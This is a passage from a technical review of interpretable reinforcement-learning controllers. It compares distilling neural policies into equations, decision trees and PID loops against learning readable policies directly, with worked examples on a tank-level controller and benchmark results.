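This weakens the claim about generalisation. A network trained to drive cautiously can also handle new tracks, and Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that a program tuned to go as fast as the original network would crash too. Slower driving may also explain part of the smoother steering. However, more than half of their networks never learned to finish a lap. An engineer can get around that by training many and keeping a good one.

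The program is short enough for standard solvers to prove properties of it. For example, Verma and colleagues proved that if the engine speed has barely changed over the last six readings, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. The proof does not use a model of the car, so it does not show whether the car stays on the track. The safety proofs for trees in the previous section established more but were harder to obtain.

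The method also did worse where actions come in a few fixed levels, so the case for formulas applies mostly to continuous actuators. On cart-pole, where the controller can only push left or right, the best program scored 183 out of 200 against the network's 198, whereas VIPER had earned the full return with a three-node tree.

### Growing an equation

Writing a sketch requires knowing roughly what the answer looks like. Symbolic regression needs less guidance, because it searches for the form of an equation as well as its constants. It usually relies on genetic programming, which repeatedly selects the better equations and combines them to produce new ones.

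The method stores each candidate equation as a tree of operators, variables and numbers. $50+40e-60v$ has nine nodes, five for the numbers and variables and four for the operators between them. Adding the term $200e^3$ brings it to 15. *SymTorch* (2026) describes how PySR, a popular program for symbolic regression, evolves several populations of these equations separately. PySR repeatedly draws a few equations at random, usually two, and compares their fitness, a score that combines accuracy with the number of nodes. It usually picks the fittest to copy. It then either mutates the copy by changing, adding or deleting a node, or swaps one of the copy's branches with a branch from another fit equation. A swap might add $-60v$ to $50+40e$, for example. PySR keeps the altered copy with a probability that depends on its fitness.

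The penalty on length keeps the equations from growing ever longer to match every small variation in the network's output. *Generalized Parton Distributions from Symbolic Regression* (2025), a physics paper that uses PySR, notes that a fixed penalty leaves few long equations in the population. PySR therefore adjusts the penalty as it runs to keep about the same number of candidates at each length.

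The search returns a list containing the most accurate equation found at each length, which *GESR* (2026) describes as a Pareto frontier between error and complexity. For the tank, with invented errors, it might look like this:

| Nodes | Equation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50$ | 90 |
| 5 | $50+40e$ | 12 |
| 9 | $50+40e-60v$ | 4.0 |
| 15 | $50+40e+200e^3-60v$ | 1.2 |
| 31 | a long expression | 1.0 |

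Someone then has to choose one of the five equations. *Learning Fast Monomial Orders for Gröbner Basis Computations* (2026), which distils learned strategies for computer algebra, uses the software's default rule. This rule discards every equation whose error is more than 1.5 times the lowest, then picks the one with the highest score, which measures how sharply the error fell for each node added. Here it discards the first three equations and picks the one with 15 nodes. But the rule is based only on agreement with the network. A plant engineer could run all five equations in a simulator and might find that nine nodes are enough.

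### Equations fitted to networks

A pendulum experiment shows how much the extra length can help. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) distils a small network that swings a pendulum up and balances it into a program. The search tries replacing each part of the current program with every valid expression up to a certain size, and keeps the version whose actions are closest to the network's. It then runs that version, adds the states it reached and the network's actions in them to the data for comparison, and repeats. A replacement can contain the part it replaces, so programs can grow well beyond the size that one search could cover.

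After four rounds the search had a formula that could swing the pendulum up and balance it. With $\theta$ for the angle from upright and $\omega$ for the angular velocity, it reads

$$u=\sin\theta\cdot\cos\!\left(e^{\operatorname{sign}(\omega-1+e^{2\cos\theta})}\right)$$

This formula is simpler than it looks, because the sign function returns only 1 or −1, apart from the borderline case of zero. The cosine and the outer exponential turn these into −0.91 and 0.93. The formula therefore applies a torque of $-0.91\sin\theta$ if $\omega+e^{2\cos\theta}$ is above 1, and $0.93\sin\theta$ otherwise. The search had combined several functions to make two constants, and a person had to simplify them. By round 56 the program had grown to 121 symbols. It resembled the network more closely but performed only slightly better.

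Dutta, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *S-REINFORCE*, fit equations while the network is still learning. From episode 400 onward, symbolic regression fits the network's action probabilities every tenth episode. In some of these episodes the equations choose the actions, and the training corrects for the difference between the two policies. On cart-pole the resulting probability of pushing right was

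$$0.48+2\theta+0.595\,\omega$$

with $\theta$ now the pole's angle and $\omega$ its angular velocity. If the cart always makes the likelier push, it goes right whenever $\theta+0.30\,\omega$ is above 0.01. This is the same kind of sum that Al-Tamari and Kadour gave their tree by hand, and here the search found it unaided. Training with the equations reached a reward of 198, compared with 189 for the same network trained without them. However, these scores are for the combined method and do not clearly show how the equations perform alone.

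The equations from Dutta and colleagues for landing a simulated spacecraft are more revealing. The expected command to the side engines is

$$0.95\,\frac{s_4 s_5 s_7}{s_1}$$

where $s_4$ and $s_5$ are the craft's angle and angular velocity, $s_1$ is its height, and $s_7$ is 1 if one particular leg is touching the ground and 0 if it is not. So the expected command is zero throughout the flight, and the side engines stay off until that leg has landed. Then the formula divides by a height close to zero. Rewards on this task were poor with and without the equations (−275 and −295), and anyone who reads the formula can see one thing that is wrong with it. Nobody could have read that off the network's weights.

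Equations aren't always readable, though. For a molecule-design task, the same method produced nested cosines of individual bits from a 1,024-bit description of each molecule, and nobody will learn any chemistry from those expressions.

A simpler approach is to fix the list of permitted terms in advance. *SINDy-RL* (2024) fits a cubic polynomial to the network's actions and drops the terms that contribute little, which leaves at most 55 coefficients. On a pendulum mounted on a cart, the polynomial gave smoother control inputs than the network and outperformed it where the network had overfitted to one trajectory. But in a simulation of fluid flowing past a cylinder, the polynomial cut drag by only 3.7%, compared with 8.7% for the network, presumably because no cubic was close to the network's policy there.

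Losses like this support the objection in *Kozax* (2025) that a distilled formula depends heavily on the quality of the network it imitates and can lose information. Fitting only what the network adds to a rule that already works partly addresses this. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) does so in finance, with a formula that corrects the Black–Scholes rule, the textbook way to hedge an option. The formulas often preserved the network's gains over the textbook rule, but were not uniformly better than the network. A plant could similarly fit a correction to its existing PID loop, and engineers would then only need to check the correction.

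When a plant has several actuators, searching over all the actions at once quickly becomes unmanageable. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers mobile-phone networks, fits a separate expression for each action and adds a safety layer that enforces any limits the actions share. An engineer then has to read the safety layer as well as the expressions, because it can change their outputs.

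### Trees with equations inside them

In *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees*, Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020) combine decision trees with equations. Each split in their trees tests an equation instead of a single measurement, so a few splits can replace many simpler ones. The equation is a weighted sum of products of measurements raised to whole-number powers between −3 and 3. An outer search looks for the equation with the fewest terms, while an inner search sets the weights so that the split separates the network's actions well enough.

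One decision tree for cart-pole has a single split. It agreed with the network in 91% of test states and kept the pole up in every episode. The split depends on $x_0/x_2^2+3.50/x_3^2$, where $x_0$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are rescaled versions of the cart's position, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity. The formula is short, but its inverse squares are harder for an engineer to interpret than the PD sum that does the same job.

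The lunar lander needed a bigger tree, and one with 26 splits landed 93% of the time, against 94% for the network. Dhebar and colleagues then kept only the top four splits, which cut the success rate to 51%. After they re-tuned the weights to maximise the return in simulation, the small tree landed 96% of the time. The network still earned a higher average reward, 247 compared with 231, so it probably flew somewhat better.

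Because re-tuning in the simulator set the tree's final numbers, distillation was needed mainly to get the tree's structure from the network. On a five-link robot arm, a quick optimiser built the initial tree in 15 seconds and a thorough one took 18 minutes. After re-tuning, the quick optimiser's tree succeeded in 96% of episodes and the thorough one's in 99%, compared with 89% for the network. If a simulator is available, it may not be worth putting much effort into making the initial tree match the network closely.

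These trees still choose from a few fixed actions, so they would make a valve chatter. A continuous actuator needs the equations in the leaves, where they set the action. Mitrai (2025), in *Discovering interpretable piecewise nonlinear model predictive control laws via symbolic decision trees*, builds such trees for a reactor held at constant temperature. An optimiser chooses the splits and the leaf equations together. The tree controlled the reactor about as well as the model predictive controller it imitated, and better than existing interpretable models. The method needs only recorded states and actions, so it could presumably imitate a network just as well, but Mitrai did not start from a network.

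### From a network to a PID loop

Gu starts from a trained network but keeps only two constants from it. The test was the Industrial Benchmark, a simulation designed to be as difficult to control as a real plant, with delayed effects and conflicting goals. The controller adjusts three inputs to move an output to a setpoint of 70 while limiting energy use and wear. The best trained network held two of the inputs, gain and shift, constant. Gu fixed them at those values and used a PI controller, which is a PID controller without the derivative term, to adjust the third.

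The PI controller with these settings scored −203.46, marginally better than the best network's −204.92. With both inputs at neutral, a PI controller scored −291.56. Across 50 training runs, the algorithm that produced the best network either solved the task or failed badly, and one failed network drove the output to 100. The PI controller avoids that risk once somebody has found the right settings.

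The settings were gain −1 and shift +1, both at the ends of their ranges. An engineer who tried the four extreme combinations would have found them without reinforcement learning. The result is good evidence that a PI loop can match a network on this benchmark, but weaker evidence that the network was needed. Each score comes from a single simulated episode. Gu and the other authors work for a company that sells manufacturing automation.

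Reinforcement learning can also train the PID gains directly, with no network to imitate. *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (2026) shows that a digital PID controller is exactly a small recurrent network whose three weights are the gains.

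## The case for keeping the network and using the surrogate as an explanation

Verma and colleagues' readable racing program was slower than the network it imitated. A team that kept the network driving and used the program only to understand it would have lost no speed. This arrangement preserves everything the network has learned, including the parts nobody can write as a short formula.

A surrogate used only for explanation also has to meet fewer requirements than one that controls the plant. Its output can jump between fixed levels without wearing out a valve, because no valve receives it. Its errors cannot cause distribution shift, since the network's actions determine which states come next. It can also be local, because an operator who wants to know why the valve has just opened needs an explanation that covers the present state and perhaps the next ten minutes, not every state the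 tank could reach.

Keeping the network also lets engineers give different people different surrogates. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2025), in *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies*, point out that a tester, a factory worker and a technician who adjusts parameters do not share a technical language. If a readable controller replaces the network, its one form has to suit all of them.

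### A linear law weighted by what is at stake

*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* uses one of the simplest surrogates. For each action, the surrogate computes a weighted sum of the measurements, and the action with the largest sum is the most likely. Such a surrogate can't match a network everywhere, so the method concentrates on the states where the choice of action matters. The motivating example is trading, where buying and not buying earn about the same most of the time and much of the profit comes from a few large price moves.

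The method rests on a lower bound on how much return $\eta$ the surrogate $\hat\pi$ gives up compared with the network $\pi^*$:

$$\eta(\hat\pi)-\eta(\pi^*)\;\ge\;\sum_s d(s)\sum_a \hat\pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\;-\;\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)^3}\,\lVert\hat\pi-\pi^*\rVert_\infty^2$$

Here $d(s)$ measures how often the network visits state $s$, and $A(s,a)$ is again the advantage of action $a$ over following the network. If the network is good, few actions have a positive advantage, and the sum is strongly negative only when the surrogate favours actions much worse than the network's in states the network visits often. The penalty term after the sum grows with the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any one state.

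The bound is a very weak guarantee. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, no policy can earn more than 100, but if the surrogate is certain to take a different action from the network in one state, the penalty alone is almost 2 million. The bound is more useful as a guide for training. The algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the expected advantage and shrink the squared differences in action probabilities. Li and colleagues use much the same two quantities to build their trees.

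Unlike VIPER, the method works from a fixed recording and does not need to query the network again. But the recording must include the network's Q-value for every available action, and ordinary plant logs do not include these values.

The weighting helped most on a pendulum task with 100 numbered actions, many of which produced the same force. Plain imitation counts a harmless duplicate as an error, but the advantage is the same for both actions. Adding the advantage raised the average return and made it vary less across six training runs. On mountain car, where small errors do little harm, plain imitation was already good enough.

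In the trading case, the original policy was a set of boosted decision trees, which are about as hard to read as a network. Importance scores for the original suggested that most of its inputs mattered. The linear surrogate came down to one rule that a trader can understand and argue with: buy when the volume at the best buying price exceeds the volume at the best selling price, and sell short when it is lower.

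The simulation had no transaction costs, so the rule describes a policy for a market unlike real ones. It is also unclear how closely the original policy follows the rule, because *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* compares the two policies' profits but not how often they make the same trade. A surrogate trained partly on return can earn similar profits from different trades.

### Reading the gains, and where they mislead

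Take the tank's linear law, $u=50+40e-60v$, where $e$ is how far the level is below 2.0 m and $v$ is how fast it is rising. The 50 is the valve opening when all is well. The 40 means that the valve opens by four percentage points for every 10 cm the level is low. An engineer might rewrite the law as

$$u=50+40\,(e-1.5\,v)$$

and see that it responds to the error expected in a minute and a half if the level keeps moving at its present rate. At 1.8 m and rising by 0.1 m a minute, the valve opens to only 52%, because the level is already recovering. The engineer can compare these gains with those of the PID loops elsewhere on the site.

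Now suppose the network reacts more strongly, opening the valve by 100 points per metre of error when the level is steady. The valve is then fully open at or below 1.5 m and shut at or above 2.5 m. A least-squares fit to levels spread evenly between 0.5 and 3.5 m gives roughly $u=50+48e$.

| Level | Network | Single linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 100% | 122% |
| 1.5 m | 100% | 74% |
| 1.9 m | 60% | 55% |
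| 2.0 m | 50% | 50% |

Although the surrogate's $R^2$ is 0.89, its gain is less than half the network's near the setpoint, where the tank spends nearly all its time. An engineer worried about oscillation would conclude from the surrogate that the controller is gentle when it is aggressive.

The fix is easy in this example because a valve obviously stops at 0 and 100%, so engineers can fit a law with those limits built in. A network's output may also level off at 80% for unknown reasons, and then they have to estimate that limit from the data when they fit the surrogate.

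### One law per region

Deproost and colleagues let the data decide where one law should end and another begin. Their surrogate is a set of reference points, each with its own linear law, and every state uses the law of the nearest point. This divides the states into what mathematicians call Voronoi cells. The method builds them as the network runs:

1. Start with one reference point and one law.
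2. Run the network for an episode, assign each state to its nearest reference point, and fit each law to the states in its cell.
3. At intervals, go back over the latest episode. If a law's average error within its cell exceeds a limit, and the current state is far enough from the reference point, make that state a new reference point with a new law.
4. At longer intervals, merge neighbouring cells whose laws have nearly the same coefficients.
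5. Stop changing the cells for the last fifth of the episodes and only refine the laws.

For a continuous version of mountain car, where the force runs from −1 to 1, the limit on the mean squared error was 0.00001. One surrogate had 32 cells. In one of them, near the top of the hill, the force is $0.974+0.007x+0.701v$, where $x$ is the car's position and $v$ its velocity. The velocity never exceeds 0.07, so the $x$ and $v$ terms add about 0.05 at most, and an engineer can read the law as "full force forward". Another cell's law amounts to full force backward. The surrogate therefore has separate regions for saturation, which the tank example needed.

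Deproost and colleagues meant these surrogates as explanations but also tested them as controllers. On mountain car, the surrogates' average return over 40 distillations was 93.53, against 93.48 for the network, though the worst run returned only 71. The other task was to cross a square to a goal while avoiding a pit in the middle. There the surrogates averaged 12.7 over 85 distillations, against 16.6 for the network. About 13% of those runs were outliers, with an average of −8.0, and falling into the pit carries a 10-point penalty. So the surrogates described the network worst around the pit, the only hazard on the map, where an operator would most want an accurate explanation.

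The cells are also hard to describe in words. A reader has to compare distances to all the reference points to find out which law applies. Deproost and colleagues concede that a future version should draw its boundaries along the measurements, as decision trees do.

Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, had already combined linear formulas with such boundaries. Their formulas estimate the network's Q-function instead of its actions, with a separate tree for each action. As the network plays, the method adjusts the formula in each leaf towards the network's Q-values. When a formula is no longer improving by enough, the method splits the leaf at the threshold that leaves the least variation in Q on either side.

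A leaf in the "push right" tree might have a large positive weight on the pole's angle, meaning that pushing right has a higher expected return the further the pole leans right. To see why the network pushes right rather than left, an engineer subtracts the "push left" tree's formula from the "push right" tree's. The difference explains the choice in terms of expected return, which a surrogate fitted only to actions cannot do.

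The trees are large, however. Green and Sheppard, in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, removed branches that predicted new data worse than the formula above them. For one cart-pole network, this cut the number of leaves from 121 to 64 and the median error in Q from 3.3 to 1.2. Even 64 formulas is a lot for a task with four measurements. The trees also performed poorly at the task despite their close Q-values, and none scored above 75 out of 500.

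### Showing what the network will do next

Someone who has to approve an action may care more about what it will lead to than about the rule behind it. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) therefore builds a tree of likely future actions from the current state. For the tank, such a tree might show the valve at 65% now, then an 80% chance that it will drop to 55% and a 20% chance that it will stay at 65% because demand has risen.

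The method starts many simulated copies of the plant in the current state, applies the network's action to all of them, and advances them by one step. It then groups the copies by the action the network would take next. Copies for which the network would take a rare action join the group whose action carries the smallest penalty for them, as long as the total penalty stays below a set limit. Each group becomes a branch, and the process repeats until a branch has too few copies or reaches the maximum depth. Every node records its action, the probability of reaching it, the expected return and some example states.

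Mern and colleagues used a surrogate tree to explain a network that decides the order in which cities start vaccinating during an epidemic. The tree showed that the network favours cities with many people still susceptible, where the vaccine has time to work, over the most heavily infected cities. In a computer-security task, the tree showed that the network keeps scanning one part of the system and cleans a machine only after detecting malware.

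When Mern and colleagues restricted the vaccine network to the actions in its trees, its score fell by 1.6%. LIME, a popular method that fits a linear model around a single input, lost 23.0%. The comparison favors the trees because the network still chose among their branches at every step. The 1.6% drop reflects the effect of leaving out rare actions, not how well a person could predict the network's behavior from the tree. The tree method also needs a simulator, and because it groups identical actions, a continuous valve setting would first need to be rounded to one of a few levels.

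### Answering "why"

An engineer can read the reasons for a decision tree's output from the tree itself with almost no extra work. The tank's four-leaf tree opens the valve to 65% because the level is below 2.0 m and falling faster than 0.02 m a minute. For a 55% opening, the level would have to be falling more slowly.

Bewley and Lawry's *TRIPLETREE* (2021) builds a tree whose leaves predict the expected return and how fast each measurement will change, as well as the action. The algorithm chooses splits using a weighted sum of three scores, one for each prediction, whereas CART scores them on the actions alone. The tree also records how often the controller moves from each leaf to the others, so an engineer can trace likely paths through the states. The method needs only a log of states, actions and rewards, so it would suit a plant that bought its controller from a supplier who won't disclose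 how it works.

People often explain an action by what it makes possible later. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) collected 240 explanations that people wrote of an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II, and future actions were among the most common elements. Its method therefore combines a surrogate tree, which has only as many leaves as there are actions and supplies the reasons; a diagram of causes and effects, which removes reasons that have no bearing on the action; and a second neural network, which predicts the later action. If a user asks why the agent is not building barracks, the method can explain that the agent has fewer troops than it needs and that training more will enable an attack.

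The small tree predicted the agent's actions with 97% accuracy on StarCraft and cart-pole, but only 73% on the lunar lander and 68% on a walking robot. Larger trees were hardly more accurate. On the walking robot, almost a third of the explanations would therefore come from a tree that would have chosen a different action from the agent's.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, pass the tree's path to a language model, which turns it into an explanation in ordinary prose. They tested this on simulated rescue workers that followed known rules, so they could check the explanations. Some workers explored every room before clearing any rubble. In situations where exploring and clearing would look the same, the explanations identified the exploring strategy 90% of the time. Without the tree's path they never did, because the language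 model defaulted to describing rescue workers as clearing rubble straight away.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin's objection applies to all of these methods. If the plant still needs the network, any explanation of the network must be wrong somewhere, and readers cannot be sure where.

A surrogate that chooses the same action as the network can still explain it wrongly, because it can reach that action from different measurements. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on things like age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

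The same can happen in a plant. Suppose the tank's network relies on a flow meter in the outlet, while the surrogate relies on how fast the level is falling. The two agree for years, until the flow meter sticks and the network does something the surrogate can't explain. The engineers now have two models to troubleshoot, as Rudin warns, and the surrogate would lead them to check the level sensor instead of the flow meter.

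Rudin also doubts that the network is needed. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the best and worst algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. The gap can be large in control, as the lap times in the racing experiment show. But her argument still narrows the case for using a surrogate only as an explanation. If the surrogate performs as well as the network, as most of Deproost and colleagues' did on mountain car, engineers might as well use it as the controller. A surrogate that performs much worse may be missing whatever makes the network good. This problem applies less to local surrogates, because a tree that covers only the next few actions isn't meant to run the plant.

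### What the replies require

Zhang and colleagues answer that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful. People use rough mental models to predict what other people, pets and robots will do, and they plan quite well even though the models are wrong in detail. Their reply is reasonable if somebody knows where the rough model fails. An overall figure such as 90% agreement is not enough to establish this, since the disagreements may all occur around the pit.

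Explanations are easier to check in a control room than in a court because the network and the surrogate can run side by side. Software can compare their actions at every step and withhold the explanation when they differ by, say, more than five percentage points of valve opening. It can test a claim such as "the valve would be at 55% if the level were falling more slowly" by feeding that altered state to the network. It can also change one sensor reading at a time to see which ones affect the network's output, which would have exposed the reliance on the flow meter. Without such checks, it is more honest to call these surrogates "summaries of predictions", as Rudin suggests, than to call them explanations. Operators cannot be left to do the checking, because participants in Zhang and colleagues' study could not reliably spot false statements.

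Surrogates also help engineers find faults before a controller goes into service. Bewley and Lawry applied their tree to the highest-scoring lunar lander in a public collection, and it revealed faults that the score did not reflect. Although the task is symmetrical, the craft took a wider path when it approached from the right, sometimes missing the landing zone and then shuffling along the ground to reach it. It also straightened smoothly when tilted one way but tended to overshoot when tilted the other, a classic sign of poor tuning.

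Rudin's 10% matters much less here, because a false lead wastes one test. Engineers have to run that test on the network itself, since the tree generated the suspicious paths and may have a fault that the network lacks, as Bastani and colleagues' Pong tree did. They also need time to retrain the network if it has the fault.

A surrogate that shows no faults is weak evidence that the network has none. Bewley and Lawry's tree summarised 100,000 observations in 450 leaves, so averaging within a leaf could easily hide a rare failure, and the tree could not show a failure that never occurred in the recording.

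## The case for learning a readable controller from the start

Engineers distil networks because they have already trained a controller that they can't read. Some researchers prefer not to train one. They choose a readable form first, such as a tree with at most 16 leaves, and search within it for the policy with the highest return.

Advocates of learning a readable controller directly regard imitating a network as an unnecessary step. A network can learn intricate behaviour that a small tree cannot represent, and a poor copy of an excellent policy can perform worse than a simple policy that behaves differently.

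### Why the best small policy may not resemble the network

In *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) designed a driving game called PotholeWorld to show this. The road has three lanes. The first gives slightly less reward per unit of distance than the other two, but those contain potholes, which carry a larger penalty. The policy observes only its position along the road.

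Suppose, with invented numbers, that the road has ten stretches, each worth 4 points in lane 1 and 5 in lane 2 or 3. A pothole costs 10 points. Lane 2 has potholes on four stretches, lane 3 has them on the other six, and lane 1 has none. A network can weave between lanes 2 and 3, miss every pothole and score 50. A tree with a single leaf has to stay in one lane. Imitation picks lane 2, because the network drives there most often, and scores 10. Lane 1 would score 40, but imitation can't pick it, however much data it has, because the network labels every stretch "lane 2" or "lane 3".

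When Topin and colleagues limited the depth of the trees, directly learned trees earned more reward in the real game than VIPER's did. The directly learned trees took lane 1 wherever they were too shallow to dodge the potholes.

The method behind these trees makes each test in the tree an action. For the tank, a decision might start with the level bounded between 0 and 4 m. The policy can either set the valve or compare the level with a threshold, such as 2.0 m. A comparison narrows the bounds to 0–2 m or 2–4 m and incurs a small penalty, which favours short trees. Once the policy sets the valve, the bounds return to 0–4 m for the next decision. Ordinary reinforcement learning can train a network to make these choices. The network is equivalent to a tree as long as it receives only the bounds and not the level itself. The tree has one node for each comparison and one leaf for each valve setting.

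Without a depth limit, the best of the three direct versions averaged 49.2 on PotholeWorld, where the maximum is 50, compared with 46.3 for VIPER. Another direct version averaged 45.4 with trees that made about one comparison, while VIPER needed a depth of at least six for its 46.3. On the other two tasks, imitation did just as well on return. VIPER scored a perfect 200 on cart-pole with trees of depth two, matching the best direct version and slightly beating the other two. Imitation can therefore lead to lower returns, but the clearest example comes from a game designed to put it at a disadvantage.

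### Growing a tree only when it pays

Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019), in *Conservative Q-Improvement*, start with a single leaf, which for the tank would mean one valve setting at every level. The leaf keeps a running estimate of the Q-value of each action. It also keeps separate estimates for the two halves that each possible split would create. The method values a split at

$$G=f\left[f_L\left(\max_a Q_L(a)-Q(a_t)\right)+f_R\left(\max_a Q_R(a)-Q(a_t)\right)\right]$$

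where $f$ is how often the system reaches the leaf, $f_L$ and $f_R$ are how often it falls on each side of the split, and $Q(a_t)$ is the leaf's current estimate for the action just taken. A split at 2.0 m scores well because the tank needs a more open valve below that level and a less open one above it. If the same action is best on both sides, the gain on one side roughly cancels the loss on the other and $G$ stays near zero. Older methods would often split there anyway, because the split makes the value estimates more accurate.

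The tree splits when $G$ exceeds a threshold. The threshold shrinks by 0.01% at each step without a split and returns to its starting value after each split, so the most valuable splits tend to come first.

Roth and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. An older tree-growing method averaged 194 nodes and a reward of −75.7, while theirs averaged 20 nodes and −18.6. With settings chosen for small size, their method produced seven nodes in every run and earned about −18.8 in nine runs out of ten, but failed in the tenth. Those settings included a starting threshold of 10 million, which takes about 160,000 steps to shrink to 1. Training lasted 500,000 steps, enough for about three splits. Three splits make exactly seven nodes, so the length of training probably fixed the tree's size.

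Roth and colleagues did not compare their trees with distilled ones. Their method also can't undo a split, so a bad split at the top of the tree stays there.

### Improving a whole tree at once

Policy-gradient methods are a common way to train networks for control. They run the current policy, estimate the advantage of each action it took, and make actions with a positive advantage more likely. In a network, the gradient determines how to change each weight to do this. The thresholds in a decision tree have no useful gradient, because moving one slightly has no effect until some recorded state crosses it, and then the action jumps.

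DTPO, the method that Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, propose, gets around this by rebuilding the tree:

1. Run the current tree for 10,000 steps and estimate the advantage of each action taken.
2. Calculate slightly better action probabilities for each recorded state. "Push right" might go from 50% to 60%.
3. Fit a completely new tree to those probabilities with standard regression software, and keep it if it improves the training objective.
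4. Repeat 1,500 times. Every tenth round, test a version of the tree that always takes the likeliest action, and return the best of these at the end.

A rebuilt tree can drop an early split that turned out badly. But each new tree learns only from the latest recording, which has to be long enough to cover everything the previous tree did well.

Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, with at most 16 leaves per tree. VIPER had the higher average return on ten tasks and DTPO on seven, although several of the gaps are within the noise of three training runs. The table shows the returns on five tasks for both methods, VIPER's teacher, and a network trained by policy gradients.

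| Task | VIPER tree | VIPER's teacher | DTPO tree | Policy-gradient network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D navigation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.3 | 53.2 |
| Frozen lake, 12×12 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Noughts and crosses | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Frozen lake, 8×8 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Pendulum | −207 | −154 | −628 | −149 |

The first two rows are weak evidence about imitation because one of the networks failed in each. The Q-learning network that VIPER learned from failed at 3D navigation, and the policy-gradient network failed on the large frozen lake. In both cases, the tree performed about as well as the network trained in a similar way. The other three rows are more informative because both networks did well. On noughts and crosses, the directly trained tree beat the one that imitated an almost perfect teacher, which is consistent with the detour argument. On the pendulum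 and the smaller frozen lake, imitation did much better.

Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, distill a network trained by policy gradients, as their own method is, so that the training methods don't differ. Their method, SYMPOL, adjusts one tree throughout training instead of rebuilding it. Each node stores a score and a threshold for every measurement, and tests the measurement with the highest score against its threshold. Each test gives a yes-or-no answer when the tree acts, but SYMPOL ignores the rounding to yes or no when it calculates how to adjust the scores and thresholds, so that it has a usable slope.

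A small change near the top of a tree can change which inputs reach all the branches below it. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience between updates as training proceeds, up to 128 times the initial amount.

| Task | SYMPOL tree | Distilled tree, depth 8 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −75 | −72 |
| Mountain car | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |
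| Lunar lander | −57 | −150 | 241 |
| Maze with lava | 0.953 | 0.799 | 0.760 |

On the five control tasks, SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes after pruning, compared with 292 for the distilled trees. Marton and colleagues also ran VIPER on the tasks with a fixed set of actions, and it scored about the same as the simpler distillation in the table. Imitation matched or slightly beat SYMPOL on acrobot, mountain car and three of the easier mazes. SYMPOL did clearly better on the pendulum and in the maze with lava, where it also beat the network.

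The pendulum results contradict those of Vos and Verwer, whose distilled tree did far better than the directly trained one. The tasks differ in that Vos and Verwer allowed only full torque in either direction, while Marton and colleagues allowed any torque in between. SYMPOL gives each leaf its own fixed torque, so if it controlled a valve, the valve would still jump between settings.

Reading one of SYMPOL's trees showed a fault that was not apparent from its score of 0.939. In a maze where the goal was always in the top right corner, the agent had learned to keep an empty square on its left and to avoid stepping into lava. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal, the agent got stuck. They retrained it with the goal and lava in random places and got another readable tree, which solved the new mazes. If the tree had only been an explanation of a network, they would have had to confirm that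 the network had the same fault, then distil a new tree after retraining.

### Evolving equations on a model of the plant

DTPO practises for 15 million steps, which no operator would allow on a running reactor. Genetic programming reinforcement learning, which Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, introduced, uses recorded plant data instead. It first trains a neural network to predict how the plant responds to each action. It then evolves equations by selection and recombination, as symbolic regression does, but scores each equation $\pi$ by its average return when it controls the model from a set $S$ of starting states:

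$$F(\pi)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{k}r_{k}$$

This score needs no network policy to match. The search again produces a list of equations of increasing complexity, and an engineer chooses one.

Hein and colleagues tested whether learning a readable controller from the start beats imitating a neural one. For the imitation method, they trained a neural policy on the same plant model and fitted equations to its actions. They ran both methods ten times on three tasks and measured performance as a penalty, so lower is better. They scored each equation's complexity by adding 1 for each variable or plus sign, 2 for each division and 5 for each "if".

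On mountain car, the two methods nearly tied. The neural policy had a penalty of 41.0 on the model, and evolved equations of complexity 5 or more had a median of 41.8. Even the simplest equation, which sets the force equal to the car's velocity, got the car up the hill.

In the cart-pole task, the neural policy did slightly better on the model, with a penalty of 27.1 against 27.5 for evolved equations of complexity 13 or more. On the true system, evolved equations of complexity 11 or more had a lower median penalty than the network. Equations fitted to the network did worse than evolved ones at almost every level of complexity and varied much more between runs.

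The third task was the Industrial Benchmark, on which Gu later tested a PI controller. The neural policy had a penalty of 165.5 on the model and a complexity of 43,617 by the same count. Equations that imitated it broke down completely on the true system. Evolved equations outperformed the network there from complexity 11 upwards. (Hein and colleagues give the results on the true systems as plots, without listing the penalties.)

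This is good evidence against the basic distillation method, but weaker evidence against distillation in general. The regression used states that the neural policy visited in the model, without correcting for distribution shift or giving extra weight to critical moments. On the Industrial Benchmark, it also fitted the three actions separately. VIPER and Verma and colleagues' program search were both designed to address distribution shift.

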